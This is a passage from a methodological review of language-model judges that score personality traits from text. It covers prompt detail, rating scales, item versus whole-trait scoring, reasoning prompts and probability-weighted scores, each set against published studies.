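Detail can also change a judge's strictness without improving its accuracy. In another part of the study, the ten models decided whether answers to difficult exam questions were correct. Accuracy was 96.6% with the base prompt and 96.0% with the long one, but the share of errors that involved accepting a wrong answer fell from 81% to 52%. The long prompt includes the principle that one critical error makes the whole response false, so the judges may have been following that instruction. A trait rubric with a demanding top anchor, or with a rule like the one about evidence against high scores, could lower every score in the same way.

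### Definitions and cues in interviews

The benefit of detail is less certain for interviews, which are closer to the usual material for personality scoring. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews. The models had to mark each of 100 symptoms as absent, present or not assessable, and an expert panel provided the correct answers. The prompt contained only the names of the symptoms in one condition and also included their official definitions, ten at a time, in the other.

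Average accuracy was 0.63 without definitions and 0.61 with them. The two best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, improved from 0.70 to 0.72, or about six more correct answers out of 300. Two others improved, including GPT-OSS-20B, which was the weakest model without definitions and gained the most from them (0.40 to 0.54). Six got worse, most of all Qwen3-Next, which fell from 0.66 to 0.53. The strongest models may be able to use a long definition while weaker ones lose track of the interview, though GPT-OSS-20B doesn't fit that explanation. If it is right, definitions may help present-day judges, which are stronger than any of these models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also cite work by Thakur and colleagues in which long or complex prompts made judges less accurate.

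Symptom names such as "motor restlessness" are technical terms, and their definitions are probably in a model's training data. The same is true of the Big Five. A definition that repeats what the model already associates with extraversion can't add much. Definitions should help more when the researcher means something unusual by a trait, or when the scale points need explaining.

*Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model* is a more direct test on personality. It compares a zero-shot prompt, which contains no worked examples, with a prompt based on psychologist David Funder's theory of how people judge one another correctly. According to the theory, the person has to do something relevant to the trait, and the judge has to have a chance to see it, notice it and interpret it correctly. The prompt based on this theory tells the model to find behavioral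 cues in an interview and use them for the rating.

The researchers used two existing sets of interviews with human ratings. In 218 job interviews about past behavior, the cue-based prompt's scores agreed better with the human ratings than the zero-shot prompt's did. In 303 life-story interviews, the two prompts did about equally well. Perhaps the results differed because job interviewers ask about particular actions, which provide clear cues to collect, while a life story may convey personality more through how the person tells it. This is a guess, but it fits the checklist results, in which the judge and people agreed on observable content but much less on tone.

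The researchers also compared the cues the model found with those human raters had marked, and the overlap was moderate. Similar scores can therefore be based on partly different evidence. This is a reason to read the quotations a judge supplies, which Zhang and Ji's prompts make possible, as well as check whether the final scores agree.

### Reference examples

Reference examples show a judge how people used the scale more directly than a description can. Vaugrante and Hagendorff chose texts on which the human raters largely agreed and whose average rating was close to a whole number on the scale. No text averaged exactly 7, the top of the scale, so any text averaging at least 6.7 could serve as an example of that rating. They kept the examples out of the test texts.

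The short prompt added three examples and fuller instructions to the base prompt. Alpha for toxicity rose only from 0.910 to 0.916, and the error per text fell from 0.68 to 0.64. Unless the new instructions did harm that hid a larger benefit, the three examples contributed little. The long prompt brought a bigger gain, but it added other material as well as more examples.

A handful of examples might help more with traits, since people differ more in what they mean by "agreeable" than by "positive". But if the example of high extraversion is long and full of exclamation marks, the judge could start to reward length and punctuation. Several examples per level that differ in topic, length and style would reduce this risk. However, each example needs ratings from several human readers, which a project that chose a language model to save on human raters may not have.

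None of these comparisons changes only the anchors, or only the examples, in a prompt that scores a personality trait. The cue-based prompt comes closest, but it changes the whole approach to the interview at once. Separating the effects would take four prompts with the same scale and output format:

| | No examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare trait name** | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
| **Anchored rubric** | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |

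Running all four on 200 texts is cheap, at 800 calls per judge model, but having several people rate the texts is expensive. The raters should see the same anchors as the judge in one condition and only the trait name in another. Otherwise, anchors could again appear to help only because the judge and raters had read the same instructions.

### Coarse and fine scales

A scale from 0 to 100 seems more precise than one from 1 to 7. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, judges did come closer to the human averages on the fine scales:

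| Scale | Sentiment: error per text | Toxicity: error per text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

Rounding can explain nearly all of this advantage. The average of 10 or 15 human ratings can be 3.4, but a judge on the 1–7 scale has to answer 3 or 4. Rounding to whole numbers adds an error with a variance of about 1/12. If the judges' other errors follow a normal distribution, an error of 0.325 for sentiment on the fine scales corresponds to a variance of 0.166. Adding 1/12 and converting back gives an expected error of 0.40 on the 1–7 scale, close to the observed 0.41. For toxicity, the same calculation gives 0.60, and the observed error is 0.61. The fine scales apparently reduce rounding error without improving the judges' underlying assessments.

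This also helps explain a result that points the other way. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Weiyue Li et al., 2026), which Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, found the closest match between people and language models on a 0–5 scale. The findings don't directly conflict, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff didn't test that scale. Their human raters also used the 1–7 scale throughout, and the decimals in their scores came from averaging. A judge gains much less from being able to give a 3.4 when its scores are compared with one person's whole-number ratings. And if people have to rate on a 0–100 scale, their choice between 62 and 67 is likely to be partly arbitrary, which lowers agreement however good the judge is.

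The best scale can also depend on the model, so a scale that worked in one study may not work as well with a different model. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three of ten judges of sentiment on both seven-point scales, but eighth to tenth on the 0–100 scale.

A short scale is practical for traits because someone can describe every point on it. Nobody can write 101 distinguishable descriptions of assertiveness for a scale from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by allowing scores with one decimal place between the anchors and averaging the scores from three calls.

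However, averaging repeated calls adds resolution only if the ratings differ, and often they don't. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports on nine models that rated answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". The prompt didn't describe any of the points. In 62% of the combinations of question, company, job level and model, the model gave the same rating every time.

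Across all 4,600 ratings, the models used very little of the scale:

| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| No Hire | 0% |
| Leaning No Hire | 14.0% |
| Leaning Hire | 77.2% |
| Hire | 8.4% |
| Strong Hire | 0.4% |

The study summarizes this as 2.03 effective categories, which means the ratings are about as unpredictable as two equally common ratings would be. The number is exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is the share of each rating. Five equally common ratings would give 5.

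The evidence is weak for calling this a collapse of the scale, as the title does. All 4,600 ratings are of ten answers taken from a popular online collection of good interview answers. Any judge should rate ten decent answers similarly, and there are no human ratings to show otherwise. Judges use more of the scale when texts really differ, as they did when rating Bhandari and colleagues' steered chatbots. A fair test of whether anchors widen the range would need texts that people had rated from very low to very high.

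Scores for real texts may also bunch in the middle because many texts reveal little about a trait, and a rule like that of Nagao and colleagues turns weak evidence into a 3. The psychiatric benchmark by Lenz and colleagues avoids this with a "not assessable" category. GPT-5.1 used this category 63% of the time for nine symptoms that a clinician has to see, such as restless movements, which is sensible for a judge that has only a transcript.

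The model was also sometimes too cautious. Its most common error, accounting for 28 of 84, was to judge a symptom impossible to assess when the experts considered it absent. Clinicians erred in the opposite direction. Of the 69 symptoms on which their most common answer was wrong, 44 were ones that the experts thought nobody could assess from the interview but that the clinicians had marked as present or absent. A trait judge that could mark a trait as impossible to assess would probably leave more texts unscored than human raters do. But the researcher could then distinguish texts that show a moderate amount of the trait from texts that give no information about it.

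## Studies that compare rating items, facets and whole traits

A researcher who wants an extraversion score can ask the judge for it directly, or ask for narrower ratings, such as ratings of six facets or ten questionnaire items, and add them up. Narrow ratings are easier to tie to evidence. If a diary writer spends every evening with friends but lets them decide everything, a judge can rate her high on gregariousness and low on assertiveness, whereas a single extraversion score has to combine the two. Adding ratings up also cancels some of their errors. It is less clear whether this makes the total better than a direct score, and no study has tested it against human readers.

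### The gain from adding up ratings

The gain depends on the number of ratings (*k*), the correlation of each rating with the criterion (*r*) and the correlation of the ratings with one another (*c*). Suppose every rating and the criterion have a variance of 1. The sum then has a covariance of *k* × *r* with the criterion. Its variance is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1) × *c*, because it contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation gives

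correlation of the sum with the criterion = *k* × *r* / √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1) × *c*)

If six facets each correlate at 0.30 with the criterion and at 0.50 with one another, their sum correlates with the criterion at 1.8/√21, or 0.39. If they correlate at 0.80 with one another, the sum's correlation is 1.8/√30, or 0.33. The table shows this correlation for other numbers of ratings, again with *r* at 0.30.

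| Ratings added | *c* = 0.20 | *c* = 0.50 | *c* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Ratings of facets in one domain correlate partly because the facets go together in people. They may also correlate because the judge's overall impression affects every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. Adding up the ratings cancels errors specific to one facet, but an error that affects all six facets remains. The risk of a halo effect is probably greatest when the judge writes all its ratings in one reply, since each rating can depend on the ones before it.

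A halo effect also makes the ratings look better than they are. In the example with six facets, internal consistency is 0.86 when the facets correlate at 0.50 and 0.96 when they correlate at 0.80. A researcher who chose the format with the higher internal consistency would get worse predictions of the criterion. Language models may be prone to halo effects. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 answer questionnaires in the role of real people, and its answers were more internally consistent than human ones. A model's item ratings of someone else could be just as uniform.

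Including facets that the text gives no evidence of can lower a trait score's correlation with the criterion. If five facets each correlate at 0.30 with the criterion and at 0.50 with one another, their equally weighted combined score correlates at 0.39 with the criterion. Adding a sixth facet that correlates at 0.50 with the other five but not with the criterion lowers this to 0.33.

The formula compares a sum with one of its parts, but the researcher is choosing between the sum and a direct score for the whole trait. If the judge's direct extraversion score correlates at 0.40 with the criterion, summing six facet ratings that each correlate at 0.30 is no improvement, even with a *c* of 0.50. Only an experiment that collects both kinds of score can show which is better.

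### Recovering questionnaire answers from life stories

Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026), in *Stories of Your Life as Others*, tested how well judges can recover a personality profile from a generated story. They started from 290 real people's answers to the HEXACO-60, a questionnaire with about ten items for each of six domains: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The procedure has three steps:

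1. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a person's answers to all 60 items, along with domain scores, results on nine other scales and some biographical details. It turns them into a description of about 1,000 words, addressed to "you".
2. GPT-4.1 plays the person described and answers the 24 questions of a life story interview, in about 8,000 words.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sees only the story and rates the speaker on all 60 items from 1 to 5, a method adapted from Wright and colleagues. The researchers average the ratings into domain scores and correlate them with the real person's own scores.

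The correlation averaged 0.750 across the six domains, ranging from 0.68 for conscientiousness to 0.83 for extraversion. Using other leading models as story writers or judges usually gave similar averages, between 0.72 and 0.75. The average was 0.88 when the judge read the description instead of the story, so GPT-4.1 lost some information when it turned the description into a story.

Wigler and colleagues searched all 2.3 million words of the stories and found no sentences that nearly copied a questionnaire item, which would have made an item-by-item judge's task easy. An average story did contain about eight self-descriptions with themes similar to the items. Still, the stories express personality far more clearly than ordinary speech does. For real conversations by 248 of the same people, each about three minutes long, the corresponding correlations were between 0.05 and 0.42.

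The judges also rated 51 items from nine other scales, including four on trust and one on social anxiety. Correlations for these ranged from 0.31 to 0.65, lower than the correlation for any HEXACO domain. Narrower qualities may be harder to recover, but the life story questions may also have given the character fewer chances to show them.

The study has no direct domain scores, so it can't show whether items work better than whole traits. In a pilot with 50 people, rating all 60 items in one call gave an average correlation of 0.747, compared with 0.711 for six calls that each covered one domain. Asking for reasoning in the six-call version made no difference. The single call also costs about one-sixth as much.

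### Useful context or assumed links between traits

Wigler and colleagues attribute the single call's advantage to context, which lets a judge that rates all items together check its ratings for consistency across domains.

The gap could also be chance. With 290 people, the margin of error for the average correlation was about 0.02, which implies about 0.05 for a sample of 50, larger than the gap of 0.036. The gap is less uncertain than the two averages because the same people were scored in both formats, but Wigler and colleagues give no margin of error for it.

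If the gap is real, context could have helped in a harmless way. For example, a speaker might refuse to cover for a colleague who faked an expense report. A judge given only the agreeableness items might score the refusal as unkind, but with the honesty items in the same prompt, it may score the refusal under honesty instead.

The judge could also fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions about which traits go together. Models seem to have the necessary knowledge. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* cites a study in which the correlations that language models predicted between questionnaire scales matched human data with an R² above 0.89.

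Such assumptions can raise accuracy while distorting the scores. Suppose honesty and conscientiousness correlate at 0.30 in the population. A story makes the speaker's honesty perfectly clear but contains little about conscientiousness, so the judge's conscientiousness score correlates with the criterion at only 0.60. The judge could raise this score for honest people and lower it for dishonest ones. The table shows the effect of adjusting by the statistically best amount.

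| | Direct evidence only | Honesty also used | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness score and criterion | 0.60 | 0.63 | – |
| Conscientiousness score and honesty score | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The gain of 0.03 is about the size of the gap in the pilot. But the two scores now correlate much more strongly than the traits do, and the judge will systematically overrate people who are honest and careless. These errors would mislead anyone who uses the scores to study how traits are related. They would matter less to someone who only wants the best guess about each person.

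To help tell the two explanations apart, researchers could compare the correlations between domains in the judge's scores with those in the self-reports, for both the single call and the six calls. Wigler and colleagues don't report these correlations. Another useful test would be to make six calls, each with ten items from mixed domains. If these did as well as the single call, the original six calls may have done worse because ten similar items in a row encourage the judge to repeat one impression.

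The generated stories probably understate the risk of assumed links. Every description covered all six domains, so the story writer had material on each. A real diary may contain nothing about some domains, and the judge can then score those domains only from assumed links.

### Items and direct scores in interviews

In January 2025, researchers at Kent State University had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini score people's Big Five traits from their conversations. The models scored the traits directly and also rated the ten BFI-10 items, from which the researchers calculated a second set of trait scores. The item-based scores were more accurate.

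A larger study from the same university shows how differently a model can perform on error and on correlation. In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) had four models score interviews with 518 people, using separate prompts for BFI-10 items and whole domains. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini, which did best. Each item correlation compares the model's rating with the person's own answer to that item. The error is the average gap between the direct score and the self-report, on a five-point scale.

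| Domain | Correlations for the two items | Correlation for the direct score | Error of the direct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 and 0.06 | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| Agreeableness | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.13 | 1.47 |
| Neuroticism | 0.04 and −0.04 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| Openness | −0.01 and 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Extraversion | −0.02 and −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.94 |

Openness has by far the smallest error, but its correlation is almost zero, so the model's openness scores are almost useless for telling who is more open than whom. The correlation is highest for conscientiousness, despite a large error. Judging the model by error alone would therefore wrongly suggest that it is best at openness.

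Neither item ratings nor direct domain scores work well on these interviews. Their average correlations across all four models were 0.03 and 0.05, respectively. Zhu and colleagues report no correlations for domain scores built by adding the two item ratings, but adding them could help only slightly. It would raise the average correlation by a factor of √2, from 0.03 to 0.04, if the two ratings were uncorrelated, and by less if they were positively correlated.

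The transcripts may be part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues describe removing punctuation and stopwords, which are common words that carry little meaning alone. Their software's standard English stopword list includes "not". A judge can hardly rate "tends to be lazy" if "I'm lazy" and "I'm not lazy" look the same. But one of the model's explanations mentions fillers such as "umm", so the judges may have seen the original text.

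Models agreed much more when they scored whole domains directly than when they scored single items. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 mini with a Llama and a DeepSeek model. The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 for single items and from 0.54 to 0.76 for direct domain scores. If the models' errors on different items are independent, adding up two typical items would raise agreement only from about 0.16 to 0.28. Matching the direct scores would take about ten items per domain. The HEXACO-60 has that many, but the BFI-10 has two.

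Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models rely on different language cues when they rate single items. Another reason is probably that the interviews lacked evidence for some items. The interviewers asked about the previous day's activities, a difficult situation, how the person was coping, and recent good and bad events. The answers are unlikely to reveal whether someone "has few artistic interests", the item with the lowest agreement between models (0.02). That item was also the least stable when GPT-4.1 mini scored 50 of the interviews three times, with an intraclass correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.93 for "is outgoing, sociable".

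The three models agreed with each other most on neuroticism (0.76), but their scores for it barely correlated with self-reports (−0.10 to 0.07). The scores may reflect how anxious the speakers sounded, which human readers might also have noticed, or a mistaken assumption common to all three models.

### Text models trained on facets and items

Other researchers have trained models on texts paired with questionnaire results. These models learn from examples which features of a text go with which scores, while a prompted judge relies on what it already associates with a trait. Training can make a large difference. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* compares several ways of scoring open-ended answers and reports the worst results for models prompted without any training on the task. Although trained models aren't judges, studies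 of them can still show whether breaking a trait into parts helps to extract information from a text.

Le, Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *BIG5-TPoT*, used 5,810 stream-of-consciousness essays by students who had also filled in the BFI-2, a questionnaire with four items for each of 15 facets. The researchers trained separate versions of their model to predict domains, facets or items, and averaged the narrower predictions into broader scores. Every version gives more weight to sentences that resemble the relevant questionnaire statements.

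| Model trained to predict | Domains: average error | Domains: within half a point | Facets: within half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 0.54 | 53.6% | – |
| Facets | 0.54 | 53.7% | 44.0% |
| Items | 0.54 | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Nothing (always gives the average score) | 0.56 | 51.5% | 42.3% |

The level of detail made no difference to the average error, and none of the versions did much better than giving everyone the average score. Le and colleagues report that significantly more predictions fell within half a point of the true score when the model predicted items. But the item version also used a different statistical method, ordinal regression, which treats the answers as ordered categories and outputs whole numbers.

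Whole-number answers alone can explain nearly all of the improvement. A true facet score is the average of four whole-number answers, so it is always a multiple of 0.25, and so is a prediction from the item version. A prediction of 3.5 counts as correct for five possible true scores, from 3.0 to 4.0. A prediction of 3.6, which only the facet version can make, counts as correct for four, from 3.25 to 4.0. This gives the item version an advantage of up to about 25% on facets, even if it is no better at inferring personality from the essay, and its actual advantage is 22%. Domain scores are averages of 12 answers, so the same reasoning gives 13 possible scores instead of 12, an advantage of up to about 8%, and the actual advantage is 6%.

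In *FACET*, Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results with facets as an intermediate step. They used life story interviews with 1,332 adults aged 55 to 64. For each domain, their model learns six numerical representations of a transcript, one per facet. In each representation, people who score on the same side of the median for that facet are close together. The model then combines the six with learned weights to predict the domain. The researchers trained one version all at once; for another, they trained the facet part first and froze it before training the rest. They also trained a simpler model without the facet step. The table shows R², the share of variance in self-reported scores that the predictions explain. A negative value means that the predictions were worse than predicting the average score for everyone.

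| Domain | No facet step | Facet step, trained all at once | Facet step, trained first and frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.250 | 0.328 | 0.189 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.121 | 0.180 | 0.030 |
| Extraversion | 0.093 | 0.154 | 0.063 |
| Agreeableness | 0.014 | 0.065 | 0.032 |
| Neuroticism | 0.012 | 0.008 | −0.012 |

The model with the facet step did better than the simpler model in four domains when the researchers trained everything at once, which let training adjust the facets to improve the domain score. With the facets frozen, it did better only for agreeableness. A prompted judge is probably closer to the frozen version, because nothing adjusts how it scores assertiveness to make the extraversion total more accurate. Arumugam and colleagues caution that the simpler model also lacks other components, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the facets. All the results come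 from one test group of 266 people, without significance tests.

Some facets were much easier to detect than others. Within agreeableness, the model distinguished high from low scorers fairly well on trust (AUC 0.71) but barely on modesty (0.56). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen high scorer ranks above a randomly chosen low scorer, so 0.5 is guessing. Learned weights, which let the model favor some facets over others, gave lower errors than a plain average in all five domains. For conscientiousness, R² was 0.180 with weights and 0.128 without. A researcher who adds up a judge's facet ratings could do something similar by leaving out facets that the texts rarely reveal. The researcher should choose which to leave out using a separate set of texts, because otherwise the choice may just fit noise in the results.

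### The missing comparison with human readers

All of these studies measure success against questionnaires that the text's author or the model for a fictional character filled in. This may favor item ratings, because a self-report score for extraversion is the sum of a person's answers to certain items, and a judge that rates the same items and adds them up calculates its score the same way. If human readers judge a text by their overall impression, a direct score for the whole trait could match their judgments better.

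Questionnaire items also cover things that people know about themselves but readers often can't see in a text, such as whether the writer gets nervous easily. *Beyond Self-Reports* cites research on which traits people judge better in themselves and which others judge better. The best level of detail could therefore differ between traits, and also between self-reports and readers' ratings of the same trait.

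Planted profiles don't depend on authors' self-knowledge, but the results can reflect associations that the models share with each other and not with people. In the study by Wigler and colleagues, language models wrote the descriptions, told the stories and rated them. If models associate emotionality with confessions of weakness more strongly than people do, the story writer will include many such confessions and the judge will score them as emotionality. The scores would correlate highly with the planted profile, although human readers might see something else. Wigler and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human annotators and that all their models learned from similar English web text.

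People can recognize traits assigned to a chatbot when the traits are strong enough. In *Exploring a Gamified Personality Assessment Method through Interaction with LLM Agents* (2025), three personality psychologists rated chatbots on the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory without knowing which trait each chatbot had been assigned. The average rating on the assigned trait was above 4.5 out of 5 in every case. This confirms that the chatbots displayed the intended traits, but ratings this high can't show whether readers would distinguish a moderate level of a trait from a high one. The study also doesn't show whether a judge agrees with readers more closely on items or on whole traits.

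Testing this would require readers and judges to score the same ordinary texts. Some readers should give one overall rating per trait and others should rate its facets, so that neither of the judge's formats has an advantage because it matches the readers' format. The judge's direct trait scores and its summed facet ratings could then each be compared with the ratings from both groups.

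## Experiments on reasoning before the rating

Having a judge reason before it rates a trait has so far made little difference to trait scores, even though language models solve more math problems when they write out their working first. However, researchers use "reasoning" for four different procedures, and results for one may not apply to another.

| Procedure | What the judge does before the rating | Example |
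|---|---|---|
| Requested explanation | Writes a short justification | The café prompt's 25 words |
| Fixed steps | Follows steps that the researcher chose | Summarize the tone, find cues, justify the scores |
| Questionnaire items | Rates single items, then the whole trait | PsyCoT, a method from 2023 |
| Built-in thinking | Works through the task at length, as its developer trained it to do | Qwen 3 with its thinking mode on |

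A model with built-in thinking may think at length even when the prompt asks only for a number, so a test of a "direct" prompt against a "reasoning" prompt may compare two kinds of reasoning.

### Fixed steps in the Kent State interviews

The main evidence on traits comes from the 518 Kent State interviews. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, prompted three models to summarize the emotional tone and themes, identify cues such as responsibility or empathy, and justify the scores in two or three sentences. These steps did not raise correlations with self-report, which stayed below 0.30 with or without them.

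The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the paper's printed prompt for the condition without reasoning contains the same three steps. The two prompts differ mainly in whether the interview comes before or after the steps. One of the three models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, also has built-in thinking.

*Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, the later journal version, adds GPT-5 mini and again finds no consistent gain in accuracy from reasoning. The highest correlation without reasoning is 0.25 in both papers, so they probably share most of their runs and the problem with the prompts. With the reasoning prompt, agreement between models fell from an intraclass correlation of 0.54–0.76 for whole domains to 0.11–0.34.

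Part of the drop may come from the Llama model, whose scores bunched in the middle of the scale with the reasoning prompt. Scores that hardly vary can't agree much with another model's scores. When the researchers sorted scores into low, moderate and high, Llama was within one category of the self-report for every participant on three traits, as any judge that always answered "moderate" would be. For agreeableness and neuroticism, Llama chose the right category only 23% of the time, the lowest rate for any model's domain scores.

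The paper's explanation is that reasoning steps amplify each model's particular way of reading a text. The models' written explanations often focused on striking but misleading details. One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. The model rated this person's extraversion 4.5, but the self-reported score was 2.0. The model apparently mistook an unusual week for a typical one, and a reasoning step that asks for cues would pick out the same events again.

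In the October 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues compared direct and reasoning prompts for GPT-5 mini and trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews. The table shows correlations with self-report, with both training runs in the last column.

| Domain | GPT-5 mini, direct | GPT-5 mini, reasoning | GPT-4.1 mini, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.63, 0.63 |
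| Neuroticism | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.42, 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.39, 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09, −0.14 |

The reasoning prompt changed no correlation by more than about 0.03. GPT-5 mini reasons by default, so it probably did some reasoning under the direct prompt too. The study shows only that adding steps to the prompt doesn't help a model of this kind, at least on these interviews.

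### What training added

Training made far more difference than reasoning, so the interviews must contain information that predicts the self-reports but that the prompted judge missed. Zhu and colleagues also recovered a good deal of this information with a much simpler method. They used an embedding model to turn each transcript into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then fitted a regression to these numbers. With the best embedding model, the predictions correlated with self-report at 0.57 for conscientiousness and 0.53 for agreeableness.

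Some of this information may have little to do with how personality shows in language. The interviews come from five studies with different questions and different groups of people: firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, survivors of injury or trauma, college students and other adults. A trained model could identify a speaker as a firefighter and predict the average firefighter's score. If a third of the variance in conscientiousness scores lay between the five groups, predicting each group's average would by itself produce a correlation of √(1/3), or about 0.58, with the actual scores.

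The effect of sample size fits this suspicion. With one of the smaller embedding models, the correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.58 after training on 82 interviews to 0.48 after training on all 414. A model learning subtle signs of conscientiousness should improve with more examples, although Zhu and colleagues note that they did not tune the regression, which could also explain the decline. Correlations within each of the five groups would show how much the trained models learned about individuals, but the paper reports only pooled correlations. The advantage of training over reasoning may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

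### Reasoning when the judge already does well

The prompted judges did so badly on these interviews that there may have been no signal for reasoning to improve. The pilot by Wigler and colleagues avoids this problem because its judge recovered the profiles planted in generated life stories well. The average correlation was 0.711 without reasoning and 0.709 with it.

Wigler and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds noise that overrides the model's implicit sense of personality. But a difference of 0.002 in a sample of 50 people is too small to need an explanation. The pilot makes a large benefit from reasoning unlikely, but only for stories that express personality more plainly than most real texts do. It also tested reasoning only with six separate calls, not with the single-call format that the researchers chose for the main study.

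*A Comparative Analysis of Predictive Model and Large Language Model Approaches*, an Auburn University dissertation (Couvillion, 2025), used a better design for job interviews. It tested four prompts, which asked for either a direct rating or reasoning first, each with and without worked examples. The model scored the workplace competencies of 103 employees from part-time MBA classes in China. Its scores were more valid than those of predictive models trained on 636 other employees. The public abstract doesn't compare the four prompts, and the full text is under embargo until December 2030. Competencies also aren't traits, though interviewers often rate both from the same answers.

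### Questionnaire items as steps

*PsyCoT* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known positive result for reasoning about personality. GPT-3.5 rated an author on one questionnaire statement at a time, from 1 to 5, with its earlier ratings still in its context. After the last statement, the model chose between two labels, such as "High Agreeableness" and "Low Agreeableness". The prompt forbade explanations, so the ratings were the only visible reasoning.

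Yang and colleagues compared this with a direct choice and with the instruction "Let's think step by step". They used stream-of-consciousness essays labeled with the Big Five and forum posts labeled with the Myers-Briggs types, which divide people into two categories on each of four dimensions.

| Prompt | Essays: accuracy | Essays: macro-F1 | Forum: accuracy | Forum: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
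| Direct choice | 58.7% | 54.2 | 55.6% | 54.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 57.6% | 53.1 | 72.5% | 61.1 |
| Questionnaire items first | 59.6% | 58.4 | 74.0% | 65.2 |

Macro-F1 is the average of a judge's separate scores on the two labels, so it falls when the judge gives nearly everyone the same label. On the essays, the items raised macro-F1 by 4.2 points but accuracy by only 0.9, or about two more correct essays per trait in a test set of about 247. Most of the benefit apparently came from the judge using both labels more evenly.

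Such a gain need not carry over to continuous scores. Suppose a judge's underlying scores for six writers' agreeableness are 3.2, 3.4, 3.5, 3.7, 3.9 and 4.2, and only the last three writers are agreeable. If the judge labels everyone above 3 "high", it is right about three of the six. If it moves the cutoff to 3.6, it is right about all six. Its accuracy doubles, but the underlying scores don't change, so their correlation with the true scores doesn't either.

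Yang and colleagues averaged the item ratings into a continuous score, but they compared it with the label the judge chose rather than with the writers' questionnaire scores. The correlation exceeded 0.70 for three traits, which shows that the judge's label followed its own item ratings.

The large gains on the forum posts have other possible explanations. Most users of this forum are introverted and intuitive types, and the step-by-step prompt gained 24.5 and 36.5 percentage points on those two dimensions. On the other two, where the types are more balanced, it gained 4.5 and 2. Some of the improvement could therefore come from choosing the common type more often, though macro-F1 also rose. The users also discuss their own types, with abbreviations such as "IxxP", so a judge that works through the posts may find the answer in them.

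For neuroticism in the essays, the items lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. Yang and colleagues explain that the essays contain many negative emotions, which led the model to agree with statements such as "The author worries a lot." As in the mistake about the sociable week, a passing state looked like a lasting trait.

Much of this is now outdated. For example, GPT-3.5 sometimes answered the instruction to think step by step with "Sure, what would you like to start with?", which a current model is unlikely to do.

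### Reading a score from probabilities

Reasoning can also affect how much information a rating carries. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, the unit of text it produces. Usually the researcher sees only the number that the model then writes. But if the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can average all the numbers on the scale, weighted by their probabilities:

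score = Σ (rating × probability of that rating)

In the following invented example, a judge rates two texts for extraversion on a five-point scale, first directly and then after writing an explanation.

| Rating | Text A, direct | Text B, direct | Text A, after explanation | Text B, after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
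| 4 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Most likely rating** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Mean** | 3.35 | 2.65 | 3.03 | 2.97 |

For text A, the direct mean is 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.35. The most likely rating is 3 for both texts, but the means show that the judge leans toward a higher score for A. This difference almost disappears after the explanation, because once the judge has written that the speaker seems moderately sociable, it is nearly certain to give a 3. A different explanation of the same text might have made a 4 nearly certain.

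Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that language models judging chatbot answers spread their probabilities over a narrower range of scores when they wrote a brief explanation first. On one benchmark, scored from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

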